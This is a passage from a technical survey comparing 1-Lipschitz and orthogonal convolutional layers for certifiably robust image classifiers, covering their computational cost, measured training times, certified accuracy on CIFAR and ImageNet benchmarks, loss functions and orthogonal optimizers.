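| AOL | 155 | 1.4 | 156 | 0.28 GB |
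| BCOP | 155 | 1.5 | 156 | 0.29 GB |
| CPL | 309 | 0.6 | 310 | 0.81 GB |
| SLL | 309 | 1.4 | 311 | 0.82 GB |
| LOT | 17 | 687 | 704 | 11.5 GB |
| SOC | 773 | under 0.1 | 773 | 1.34 GB |

By this count, Cayley needs less than a quarter of the operations of an ordinary convolution, because multiplying at each frequency avoids the factor k². SOC needs the most operations. Ranking the layers by measured time gives a very different order.

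### Measured times on small images

Prach and colleagues timed the layers on an A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, using 32×32 images and a batch of 256. Their network has five blocks of five convolutions. It comes in four sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters (XS) to 100 million (L), and each size doubles the width of the one before. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* lists how many epochs (passes through the training set) each network could complete in two hours. Dividing two hours by those numbers gives the approximate seconds per epoch:

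| Layer | XS | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 9 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| AOL | 9 | 9 | 20 | 87 |
| SLL | 10 | 10 | 20 | 91 |
| SOC | 19 | 21 | 36 | 94 |
| BCOP | 57 | 58 | 77 | 300 |
| Cayley | 20 | 34 | 103 | 424 |
| LOT | 32 | 106 | 655 | out of memory |

CPL performs two convolutions but was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC performs five but was only about three times slower. Doubling the width quadruples the operations of an ordinary convolution, but its training time at most roughly doubled. Prach and colleagues infer that parallel processing and other work, such as activations and parameter updates, considerably affect training time. If so, a second convolution adds less time than its operation count suggests.

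Cayley has the lowest operation count but one of the longest running times. Its operations are complex multiplications and matrix inversions. The count includes them on the same basis as the real multiplications of a convolution, for which graphics processors and their software are highly optimized.

The count also underestimates the time BCOP takes, since computing its weights should add only about 1% to the work in the example. BCOP's time barely changed between XS and S, which suggests a fixed delay from launching many small operations one after another. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* traces the slowness of the original BCOP code to nested loops that merge the kernels.

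The cubic terms affect speed at the largest size. From M to L, AOL and SLL slowed down by a factor of more than four and SOC by 2.6, so all three ran at almost the same speed at L. In L's 4×4 layers, which have 1,024 channels, computing AOL's weights takes 2.25 times as many operations as processing the images.

LOT's largest model did not fit in 80 GB of memory because the 25 convolutions in its blocks need 67 GB for their weights, and the activations and the optimizer need more. By the formula, each of these convolutions stores about 2.7 GB, since s²c² is the same in every block.

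The comparison leaves out ECO and sandwich layers. The published code for ECO did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in this network. With sandwich layers, the gradient shrank from about 0.18 at the last dense layer to 0.0000003 at the first convolution, so the early layers could hardly train.

### Inference with stored weights

Once the weights are stored, AOL and BCOP run as fast as an ordinary convolution, while CPL and SLL still perform two convolutions. SOC becomes relatively slower at inference because it uses more terms of its series than in training.

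Cayley and LOT keep their Fourier transforms. Prach and colleagues found that Cayley was about twice as fast as LOT because it uses the real-valued transform and LOT uses the complex one. Cayley took the same time as CPL, although CPL performs two convolutions. They attribute this to Winograd's fast algorithm for small kernels, which can speed up a 3×3 convolution by up to 2.5 times.

Inference needs much less memory than training because the network keeps only the activations it is currently using. The weights of all layers still have to stay in memory, however, and those of the Fourier layers are much larger than explicit kernels. In the 256-channel example, an ordinary kernel takes 2.4 MB, Cayley's stored matrices 134 MB and LOT's 268 MB. Twenty such layers need 47 MB with explicit kernels and 2.7 GB with Cayley. Cayley takes s²/(2k²) times as much memory as an explicit kernel, which is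 57 times as much on 32×32 maps and about 2,800 times as much on 224×224 maps.

### Why explicit kernels gain from large images and batches

For AOL and BCOP, the work of building the kernel does not depend on the image size s or the batch size b. The convolution takes longer as either grows, so building the kernel takes up a smaller share of the total. For Cayley, the ratio of weight operations to those of an ordinary convolution is c/(bk²), where c is the number of channels and k is the kernel size. A larger batch lowers this ratio but a larger image does not, and the memory for s²c² numbers per layer limits the batch size.

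The adaptive scheme, AOC, builds explicit kernels as BCOP does but merges them in parallel. Its designers timed it in a slightly modified ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer residual network, on 224×224 images. With a batch of 128, the averages per batch were:

| Layer | Training time | Training memory | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
| AOC | 239 ms | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
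| BCOP | 389 ms | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 584 ms | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 664 ms | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |

They then doubled the batch size until memory ran out, and Cayley and SOC could not run batches larger than 128. AOC's training time fell from 1.75 times that of the ordinary network to 1.25 times at a batch size of 256 and 1.13 times at 512. AOC added 102, 70 and 72 milliseconds respectively, which is roughly the fixed overhead expected from the formulas.

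BCOP's extra time grew with the batch size, from 252 to 566 milliseconds, so computing the weights can't account for all of it. Its inference was also 1.48 times slower than the ordinary network's at the two larger batch sizes. The likely reason is that BCOP, unlike AOC, needs extra input channels to imitate strides. At a batch size of 512, AOC's extra time was about an eighth of BCOP's.

Boissin and colleagues report that AOC takes at most 1.13 times as long as a plain convolution to train on ImageNet at a batch size of 256. The earlier measurements give a ratio of 1.25 at that size and reach 1.13 only at 512. The 1.13 figure probably belongs to the larger batch, unless the library has become faster since. The plain network in these tests also used circular padding, so the ratios exclude any slowdown from replacing zero padding. The test protocol does not specify the graphics processor,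 and the ratios would change on another one because a faster chip does not speed up every operation equally.

Part of AOC's fixed overhead depends on how it orthogonalizes its small matrices. Its designers tried several methods in the small network of Li and colleagues. Cholesky was clearly faster than the Björck iteration but less accurate, and the two performed about the same for equal computing time. With Cholesky, the layer passed the orthogonality tests only after they loosened the tolerance to 0.05, which makes it a poor choice when a certificate depends on the layer being orthogonal.

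### Cheaper Fourier layers

BRO's cost depends on image size, as Cayley's does, but with smaller constants. At each frequency it inverts an r×r matrix instead of a c×c one, which takes about an eighth of the operations when r = c/2. It also needs no iteration, whereas LOT runs ten iterations and stores their intermediate results. Lai and colleagues report that BRO takes substantially less training time and memory than LOT, and that its inference is faster than SOC's because it does not repeat any convolutions.

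In their accuracy experiments, Lai and colleagues could fit 12 BRO layers in memory, but only six Cayley or Cholesky layers and two LOT layers in the same architecture. In a smaller ten-layer network, LOT trained at widths of 32, 48 and 64 on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-100. On the 64×64 images of Tiny-ImageNet, it ran out of memory at a width of 48, while BRO and SOC trained at every width. This agrees with the s²c² term, which is the same for 64 channels on the small images as for 32 on the large ones.

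### Minutes per epoch on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compared whole networks on ImageNet, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. LiResNet is an earlier residual network that estimates its layers' norms by power iteration and penalizes large ones. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from BRO layers, and LipNeXt is Hu and colleagues' own shift-based network.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Number format |
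|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 32-bit |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | complex |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | bfloat16 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | bfloat16 |

The billion-parameter LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but took 15% less time per epoch. Part of the gain comes from the number format. Hu and colleagues saw occasional overflows when they trained LiResNet in bfloat16, so they had to use 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers made of two 32-bit parts. The comparison changes both the architecture and the precision, so it does not separate their effects.

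LipNeXt also needs less computation for its weights. Its optimizer performs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update for each orthogonal matrix, and because these happen outside backpropagation, the network stores no intermediate results for them. The time they take grows with c³, but it does not yet dominate training time. Going from one to two billion parameters widens the network by a factor of 1.41, which would multiply training time by 2.8 if the cubic term dominated. The time only doubled, as expected if most of it goes into processing images. Hu and colleagues trained the larger network on two machines and converted its time to the equivalent for one.

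## Certified accuracy of the layer types compared

A faster layer can go into a larger network or train for more epochs, and both tend to raise certified accuracy. Published figures therefore depend on the computing budget, the loss function and the training data as well as on the layer. Hu and colleagues collected these CIFAR-10 results from earlier papers, none of which used generated training images:

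| Layer | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT | 18M | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |

The ranking of the layer types depends on the perturbation radius. CPL has the highest clean accuracy and AOL the lowest, but at a radius of 108/255 AOL's certified accuracy is 16 points higher than CPL's. At 36/255, SLL's certified accuracy is half a point higher than LOT's, but SLL has 13 times as many parameters, which may alone explain the difference.

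Certified accuracy also varies among networks built from the same layer. Hu and colleagues attribute the SOC row to the original SOC paper, but the row's figures match those that Araujo and colleagues list for a later network by Singla and colleagues, which changed the activation and added a loss term that rewards larger certificates. The original SOC network, also with 27 million parameters, reached a certified accuracy of 62.7% at 36/255 but only 30.3% at 108/255. A third SOC network, with 40 million parameters, reached 66.5% and 38.1%. At 36/255, the certified accuracies of the three SOC networks span 3.9 points, more than the 3.4 points between the best and worst of the six layers in the table.

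The SLL row contains corrected figures. Araujo and colleagues first reported 51.3% certified accuracy at 108/255, which put SLL ahead of AOL, but the figure fell to 47.1% after they fixed a constant in their code. For their smallest network, it fell only from 45.3% to 45.2%, so the error had also exaggerated the benefit of using a larger network. They published corrected results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not for Tiny ImageNet, so the Tiny ImageNet figures that later papers copy may still be too high.

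### Equal training time on one GPU

Prach and colleagues compared seven layer types using the same architecture, loss, optimizer and computing time. The architecture is a plain convolutional network without skip connections between layers. It uses MaxMin throughout, even after CPL and SLL layers, which already contain a ReLU, because that worked better in preliminary runs. Each network trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. For every combination of layer, network size and data set, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay on a held-out tenth of the training images and kept the setting with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255.

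This table gives the certified accuracy at radius 36/255 after 24 hours of training, using the network size that did best. Imagenette is a set of larger images from ten ImageNet classes.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | no result |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
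| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

SLL, which leads the first table at 36/255, comes fourth on CIFAR-10 here, and SOC moves from fifth to first. With 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. SOC's 1.1-point lead over CPL is therefore weak evidence that SOC is more accurate, but its 5.2-point lead over Cayley is too large to be due to chance.

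Limiting training hours instead of epochs penalizes networks that are too large for the time budget. The second-largest size (M) usually beat the largest. LOT did best at the second-smallest size (S), and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.6% at S to 58.7% at M. Based on measured epoch times, LOT had time for only about 130 epochs at M. But training speed alone didn't decide the ranking, since SOC and LOT train slowly and were among the best.

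Prach and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC contain a skip connection and generally did best. AOL and LOT have none but are initialized as the identity, and they generally did better than BCOP and Cayley, which have neither feature.

They suspect that MaxMin is the reason, because it reduces the variance of the signal when it alternates with layers far from the identity. Suppose the two inputs to a MaxMin pair are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The larger one averages 0.56 and the smaller one −0.56, and each has a variance of 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68. The activation preserves the length of the vector, but part of that length now comes from a constant that doesn't distinguish one image from another. If the next layer is close to the identity, the pair stays sorted and the next MaxMin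 doesn't change it. A random orthogonal layer mixes the channels, so the next MaxMin can remove more variance.

The results fit this explanation only loosely. LOT beat SLL on all three data sets where both have results, and BCOP was slightly ahead of AOL on Imagenette. The layers also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the skip connection.

Prach and colleagues found no evidence that gradients vanish in deep networks built from AOL, CPL or SLL, even though these layers can shrink vectors. CPL came second on CIFAR-10, ahead of three orthogonal layers, and the two lowest-ranked layers on that data set are orthogonal. This agrees with the evidence that training pushes the contractive layers close to orthogonality.

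On Imagenette, the three best layers were CPL, BCOP and AOL, which all build a kernel once and then use ordinary convolutions. Prach and colleagues think this approach suits larger images. Their largest BCOP network on Imagenette had a certified accuracy of only 9.8%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, so its training evidently failed. CPL also had numerical errors in the S network on CIFAR-100.

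The loss and the choice of settings both targeted a radius of 36/255, so the ranking may not hold at larger radii. CPL's certified accuracy may also be overstated, because power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm of its weights.

### Different layers in the same backbone

Lai and colleagues replaced LiResNet's main stack of convolutional layers with other types and trained every version with the same loss and millions of generated images. "Penalized" in the table is LiResNet's own method, which penalizes large norms.

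| Layer | Number in stack | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 36/255 | CIFAR-10 108/255 | CIFAR-100 36/255 | CIFAR-100 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6% | 78.2% | 54.1% | 48.9% | 27.8% |
| Penalized | 12 | 83M | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 27.6% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 48.7% | 27.5% |
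| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7% | 76.4% | 52.2% | 47.6% | 26.3% |

At a perturbation radius of 36/255, certified accuracy differs by at most 1.9 points between layer types on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. The top three on CIFAR-10 are within 0.2 points of each other, which is less than the standard error. At 108/255 on CIFAR-100, SOC, the penalized layers and Cayley all have higher certified accuracy than BRO.

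Memory limits put LOT, Cholesky and Cayley at a disadvantage. Cayley still finished close behind BRO with half as many layers, but it came last on CIFAR-10 in the equal-time comparison.

The spread is so small partly because most of the network is the same whichever layer type is used. BRO layers have half as many parameters as SOC layers, and using them in the 12-layer stack lowers the network's total from 83 to 68 million. Each SOC layer therefore has about 2.5 million parameters, and the rest of the network has about 53 million. The stack holds only about a third of the SOC network's parameters and a tenth of the LOT network's, so this design probably understates the differences between layer types.

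Lai and colleagues also compared SOC, LOT and BRO in smaller ten-layer networks trained without generated images. On CIFAR-100 at the largest width, BRO certified 36.7% at 36/255, LOT 36.1% and SOC 35.5%. On Tiny ImageNet at the smallest width, the only one at which LOT fit in memory, the figures in the same order were 28.1%, 27.9% and 26.5%. SOC came last at every width on both data sets, although it had beaten LOT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the equal-time comparison. The two results are compatible because a time limit favours SOC over LOT, whose larger networks train very slowly.

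### Why AOL and SLL lead at large radii

AOL and SLL owe much of their lead at 108/255 to the loss function. Prach and Lampert introduced this loss with AOL. It subtracts an offset m from the true class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t before computing the cross-entropy. With two classes and margin M, it equals

t · log(1 + e^{(m − M)/t}).

An offset of √2·ε asks for the margin that certifies radius ε. The slope of the loss with respect to M shows how hard training pushes on an image:

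1/(1 + e^{(M − m)/t}).

Prach and colleagues used t = 0.25 and m = 0.40, which corresponds to a radius of 72/255. An image on the decision boundary (M = 0) then gets a push of 0.83, and one with M = 1 gets 0.08, so training concentrates on images that are misclassified or nearly so. Araujo and colleagues trained SLL with the same temperature but with m = 2.12, which corresponds to a radius of 1.5. Both images then get a push of about 1. Enlarging a margin that is already safe at 108/255 reduces the loss about as much as correcting an error, so training trades some clean accuracy for larger margins elsewhere.

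Araujo and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing only the offset. These are the CIFAR-10 results for their smallest network, which the later correction barely affected:

| Offset | Target radius | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 | 1 | 73.3% | 63.7% | 44.5% | 15.3% |
| 1.5·√2 | 1.5 | 71.2% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| 2·√2 | 2 | 70.0% | 61.5% | 45.7% | 22.7% |

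Doubling the offset lowered certified accuracy by 2.2 points at radius 36/255 and raised it by 7.4 points at radius 1. The 2.2-point drop is about as large as the spread between layers in Lai and colleagues' backbone. Brau and colleagues describe a similar effect for the temperature, where larger values improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

SLL loses its lead when it is trained with the same loss as the other layers. In Lai and colleagues' backbone, its certified accuracy at 108/255 was 53.3%, lower than that of BRO, SOC and Cayley, and its clean accuracy was among the lowest. They did not test AOL in that backbone, so the evidence that AOL's lead comes from the loss is less direct. In the equal-time comparison, with the smaller offset, AOL's best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.7%, compared with 74.4% for Cayley, whereas AOL was 3 points behind Cayley in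 the published results.

### Losses that choose where to enlarge margins

Later losses are designed to avoid using the network's limited capacity on margins that don't matter. EMMA, introduced with LiResNet, sets a separate offset for each image and rival class, so that training requires a large margin mainly against the class that is close. Hu and colleagues also use EMMA to train LipNeXt, their shift-based network.

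Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss keeps the offset and temperature but multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class after the offset. With β = 1, an image with p = 0.9 keeps only a tenth of its loss, so other images have more influence on training. Singla and colleagues' loss term instead subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss, so it rewards ever larger margins on every correctly classified image. In one of Lai and colleagues' tests, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with Singla and colleagues' term and 0.284 with logit annealing.

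They support their loss with a theorem that networks of low complexity cannot give every training image a large margin. Under the theorem, the average margin loss is at least the error rate minus a complexity term. For an L-Lipschitz network, they bound that term by L times the average length of the inputs, divided by the desired margin. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of roughly 30, so with L = 1 and a margin of 0.4, the lower bound on the loss is about −150. This bound is uninformative because the loss is never negative, so the support for logit annealing comes from the experiments.

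Switching to logit annealing modestly raised the certified accuracy of LiResNet trained with generated images, mostly at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed at 78.1% at 36/255 and rose from 53.1% to 54.2% at 108/255. On CIFAR-100, the gains at these radii were 0.5 and 1.1 points. Without generated images, logit annealing slightly lowered BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, from 43.0% to 42.5%.

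### Generated training images

Extra data has a much larger effect than the choice of layer. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Lai and colleagues added 4 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and 1 million for CIFAR-100. For LiResNet, the results were:

| Data set | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
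| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 61.0% | 48.4% | 36.9% | 26.5% |

Training with generated images raises certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 points, more than four times the spread between layers in the same backbone. Unlike a larger offset, generated images improve both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii. With them, every layer in Lai and colleagues' backbone beat AOL's 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 while classifying at least 85% of clean images correctly.

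Extra training images help because 1-Lipschitz networks overfit their margins. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra data, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.5 points, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell by 2.6 points.

Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert, in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Four million extra images are more than six doublings, so at that rate they should have added around 30 points, but they added 8. Either the rate falls as the data grows, or generated images improve these networks much less than real ones do.

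### CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and newer networks

Hu and colleagues also list published results on two harder data sets, again without generated images. Where a network has two sizes, the second is for Tiny ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 36/255 | CIFAR-100 108/255 | Tiny ImageNet 36/255 | Tiny ImageNet 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 43.3% | 29.2% | 11.0% | – | – |
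| SOC | 27M | 47.8% | 34.8% | 15.8% | – | – |
| LOT | 18M | 48.8% | 35.2% | 16.2% | – | – |
| CPL | 236M | 47.8% | 33.4% | 12.6% | – | – |
| AOL | 136M | 43.7% | 33.7% | 20.7% | – | – |
| SLL | 236M, 1.1B | 47.8% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 23.2% | 12.0% |
| Sandwich | 26M, 39M | 46.3% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 53.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% | 26.2% | 8.9% |
| BRONet | 68M, 75M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
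| LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 21.8% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

LiResNet and BRONet certify more images at 36/255 than any of the older networks. At 108/255, both certify fewer than SLL on CIFAR-100 and fewer than the sandwich network on Tiny ImageNet. LiResNet and BRONet are trained with losses that emphasize smaller radii.

The smaller LipNeXt model has about as many parameters as BRONet, and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. But the two models use different losses, and LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts, so the gap can't be credited to its way of keeping matrices orthogonal.

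LipNeXt's results with generated images don't show which layer type is best either, because Hu and colleagues copy the figures for the other layers from Lai and colleagues and compare them with their own networks, which are at least three times as large. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 79.2% certified accuracy, 0.9 percentage points more than the 68-million-parameter BRO network. In 2026, Brau and colleagues declined to rank the constructions. They say the best choice depends on the memory and computing budget, the architecture and the radius, and refer readers to the 2024 comparison by Prach and colleagues.

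## Scaling to deeper, wider networks and to ImageNet

Ordinary image classifiers usually improve as they get deeper, but the early orthogonal networks did not. Singla and Feizi trained SOC and BCOP networks with 5 to 40 convolutional layers, for 200 epochs each. Their certified accuracy at 36/255 was:

| Layers | SOC, CIFAR-10 | BCOP, CIFAR-10 | SOC, CIFAR-100 | BCOP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
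| 5 | 59.2% | 58.0% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 60.8% | 58.5% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 57.4% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| 20 | 61.9% | 52.1% | 29.2% | 22.5% |
| 25 | 60.2% | 49.9% | 28.6% | 16.3% |
| 30 | 59.0% | 43.4% | 28.7% | 14.0% |
| 35 | 58.4% | 41.7% | 28.3% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 54.4% | 38.9% | 28.0% | 8.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SOC peaked at 20 layers, and its 40-layer network did worse than its 5-layer one. BCOP got worse almost from the start.

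The 40-layer BCOP network can compute everything the 10-layer one can, because a BCOP layer can equal the identity and MaxMin leaves already sorted pairs unchanged. The deeper network's 20-point deficit therefore almost certainly comes from training. Both the layers and the activation preserve the gradient's length, so vanishing gradients are not the cause.

### Residual blocks with a tight bound

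Ordinary networks became much deeper once they had skip connections, which compute x + g(x), where g is a branch of two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the whole block is 1 + K. The bound is exact only if the branch's output can change in the same direction as x does. If g rotates x by 90°, for example, the block stretches x by √2, but the bound is 2. Over 12 such blocks, the true stretch is at most 64 and the bound is 4,096, which makes every certified radius at least 64 times too small.

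Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) removed this looseness in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* by taking the activation out of the branch. Their linear residual block is

x + Conv(x),

with MaxMin after it. The sum is itself a convolution, whose kernel is the original one with 1 added to the centre weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can then estimate the norm of the merged kernel directly. If Conv(x) = −x/2, for instance, the merged norm is 1/2, whereas the usual bound would be 3/2.

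Their network, LiResNet, stacks these blocks. It can't compute anything that a plain convolutional network can't, because each block is one convolution. Any advantage has to come from training. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained three architectures with the same loss and the same width, and got these certified accuracies at 36/255:

| Blocks | Plain, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | Plain, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LiResNet, CIFAR-100 |
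|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| 18 | failed | 60.1% | 66.6% | failed | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The plain network did not converge at 18 blocks. The conventional ResNet trained at every depth but never caught up, as a loose bound would cause.

LiResNet gains little accuracy from added depth, although Hu, Zou and colleagues describe it as scaling well with depth. Its linear block stops deep networks from collapsing, but going from 6 to 36 blocks added only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on Tiny ImageNet, nearly all of it in the first 24 blocks. Widening a 12-block network from 64 to 512 channels added about 2 points on each data set.

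LiResNet's penalty on large norms works through the loss, which uses the product of the layers' estimated norms. Let K_i be the resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the true class's score F_t and the score F_i of a rival. The loss, EMMA, raises each rival's score by

K_i · min(ε, max(0, (F_t − F_i)/K_i)).

With ε = 36/255 and K_i = √2, the full offset is about 0.2. If the true class scores 2.1, a rival class at 1.6 rises to 1.8, but a rival at 2.0 rises only to 2.1, because the offset stops at a tie. A rival at 2.3 gets no offset, because the image is still misclassified. Training therefore has to get the class right before it widens the margin.

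The older loss added an offset only for the closest competing class, which changes often during training when there are many classes. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Switching to EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and between 1.2 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, for which two of the paper's tables give different results.

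*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* introduced the next version of LiResNet, which combined penalized convolutions with orthogonal dense layers. It orthogonalized the dense layers near the end of the network by the Cholesky method and added eight residual dense layers of 2,048 units, which hold about 34 million weights. The paper also improved the generated training images, so not all of its gains come from the layers. Without generated images, the later version certified 69.8% on CIFAR-10 and the original 66.9%, which suggests that the changes to the network and its training added about 3 points there.

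### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

LipNeXt, the shift-based network of Hu and colleagues, trains its orthogonal matrices directly on the manifold. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to one such matrix W. The small changes that keep W orthogonal have the form WS, where S is skew-symmetric, so the optimizer keeps only that part of the gradient:

S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), then W ← W·exp(−ηS).

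The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so its product with an orthogonal W is also orthogonal. For example, let W be the 2×2 identity and let G have rows (1, 2) and (4, 3). The optimizer drops the symmetric part of G, which would stretch or shear W, and keeps the skew-symmetric part S, which has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). With η = 0.1, the step rotates W clockwise by 0.1 radians (5.7°).

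Hu and colleagues combine this with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its squared entries and uses them to scale each entry's step. The scaling is compatible with the constraint if Adam averages S, because the averages of S are skew-symmetric, the averages of its squared entries are symmetric, and dividing the first by the second entry by entry gives a skew-symmetric matrix. The printed pseudocode instead averages WS, which is not skew-symmetric in general. Their truncated exponential assumes a skew-symmetric input, so the actual code presumably differs from the pseudocode.

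A full matrix exponential at every step would be slow. Because the learning rate is small, the exponent A is usually small as well, and a few terms of the series are enough:

| Frobenius norm of A | Terms |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | the same, plus A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | the same, plus A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

The longest of the short series takes three matrix multiplications. Computing WᵀG and multiplying W by the sum of the series take one each, which accounts for the maximum of five that Hu and colleagues report.

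The saving depends on the updates staying small. Adam typically changes each entry by at most about the learning rate. With 4,096 channels and a learning rate of 0.001, the norm of an update could therefore reach about 4, and the optimizer would need the full exponential. Hu and colleagues argue that larger models need lower learning rates anyway.

Truncation errors build up over many updates. Near the top of the five-term range, a single update can shrink a direction by 0.08%, and a few hundred such updates would shrink it substantially. The optimizer therefore uses a singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch to replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Omitting this step lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.1% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100.

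The other stabilizer adapts Lookahead, which every K steps replaces the weights with the average of the current ones and those from K steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues add up the exponents of the last K updates, return to the old matrix and apply one update with half the summed exponent. If four updates rotated a 2×2 matrix by 3°, 5°, −2° and 4°, the optimizer returns to the start and rotates by 5°, half the 10° total. For larger matrices this is only approximately the midpoint, because rotations about different axes do not commute, but the error is small when the steps are small. Without Lookahead, certified accuracy fell to 72.4% and 43.5%.

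### How this differs from a parameterization

SOC and LipNeXt both use the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix. SOC stores the exponent and rebuilds the whole orthogonal map from it in every forward pass, so backpropagation has to pass through the series used to compute the exponential. LipNeXt exponentiates only the latest change to W, after backpropagation has finished. This change is much smaller than SOC's exponent, so LipNeXt needs a shorter series.

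As with dense Cayley and exponential layers, training cannot change the sign of a matrix's determinant. This does not limit the functions LipNeXt can represent, because the absolute values in its activation give the same output when a row of W and its bias change sign.

The method does not carry over to small convolution kernels. For a convolution, multiplying W by exp(A) means merging the kernel with a second one by block convolution, which makes it wider. If A is a 3×3 kernel, the three-term series for exp(A) is 5×5, and one update turns a 3×3 kernel into a 7×7 one. After ten updates it is 43×43. Cutting the result back to 3×3 breaks orthogonality, and the singular value decomposition can't restore it, because the nearest orthogonal matrix usually corresponds to a kernel as wide as the image.

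Kernels that are already as wide as the image avoid the problem because each frequency has its own unitary matrix, which an optimizer could update separately. An optimizer could also update the dense factors inside a BCOP kernel on their own manifolds. The layer would then not need to orthogonalize the factors, but it would still have to merge them and backpropagate through the merging for every batch.

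### Shifts in place of convolutions

Because an orthogonal convolution with one channel per group can only shift its input, Hu and colleagues use fixed shifts and learn only the matrices that mix the channels. One LipNeXt block works as follows:

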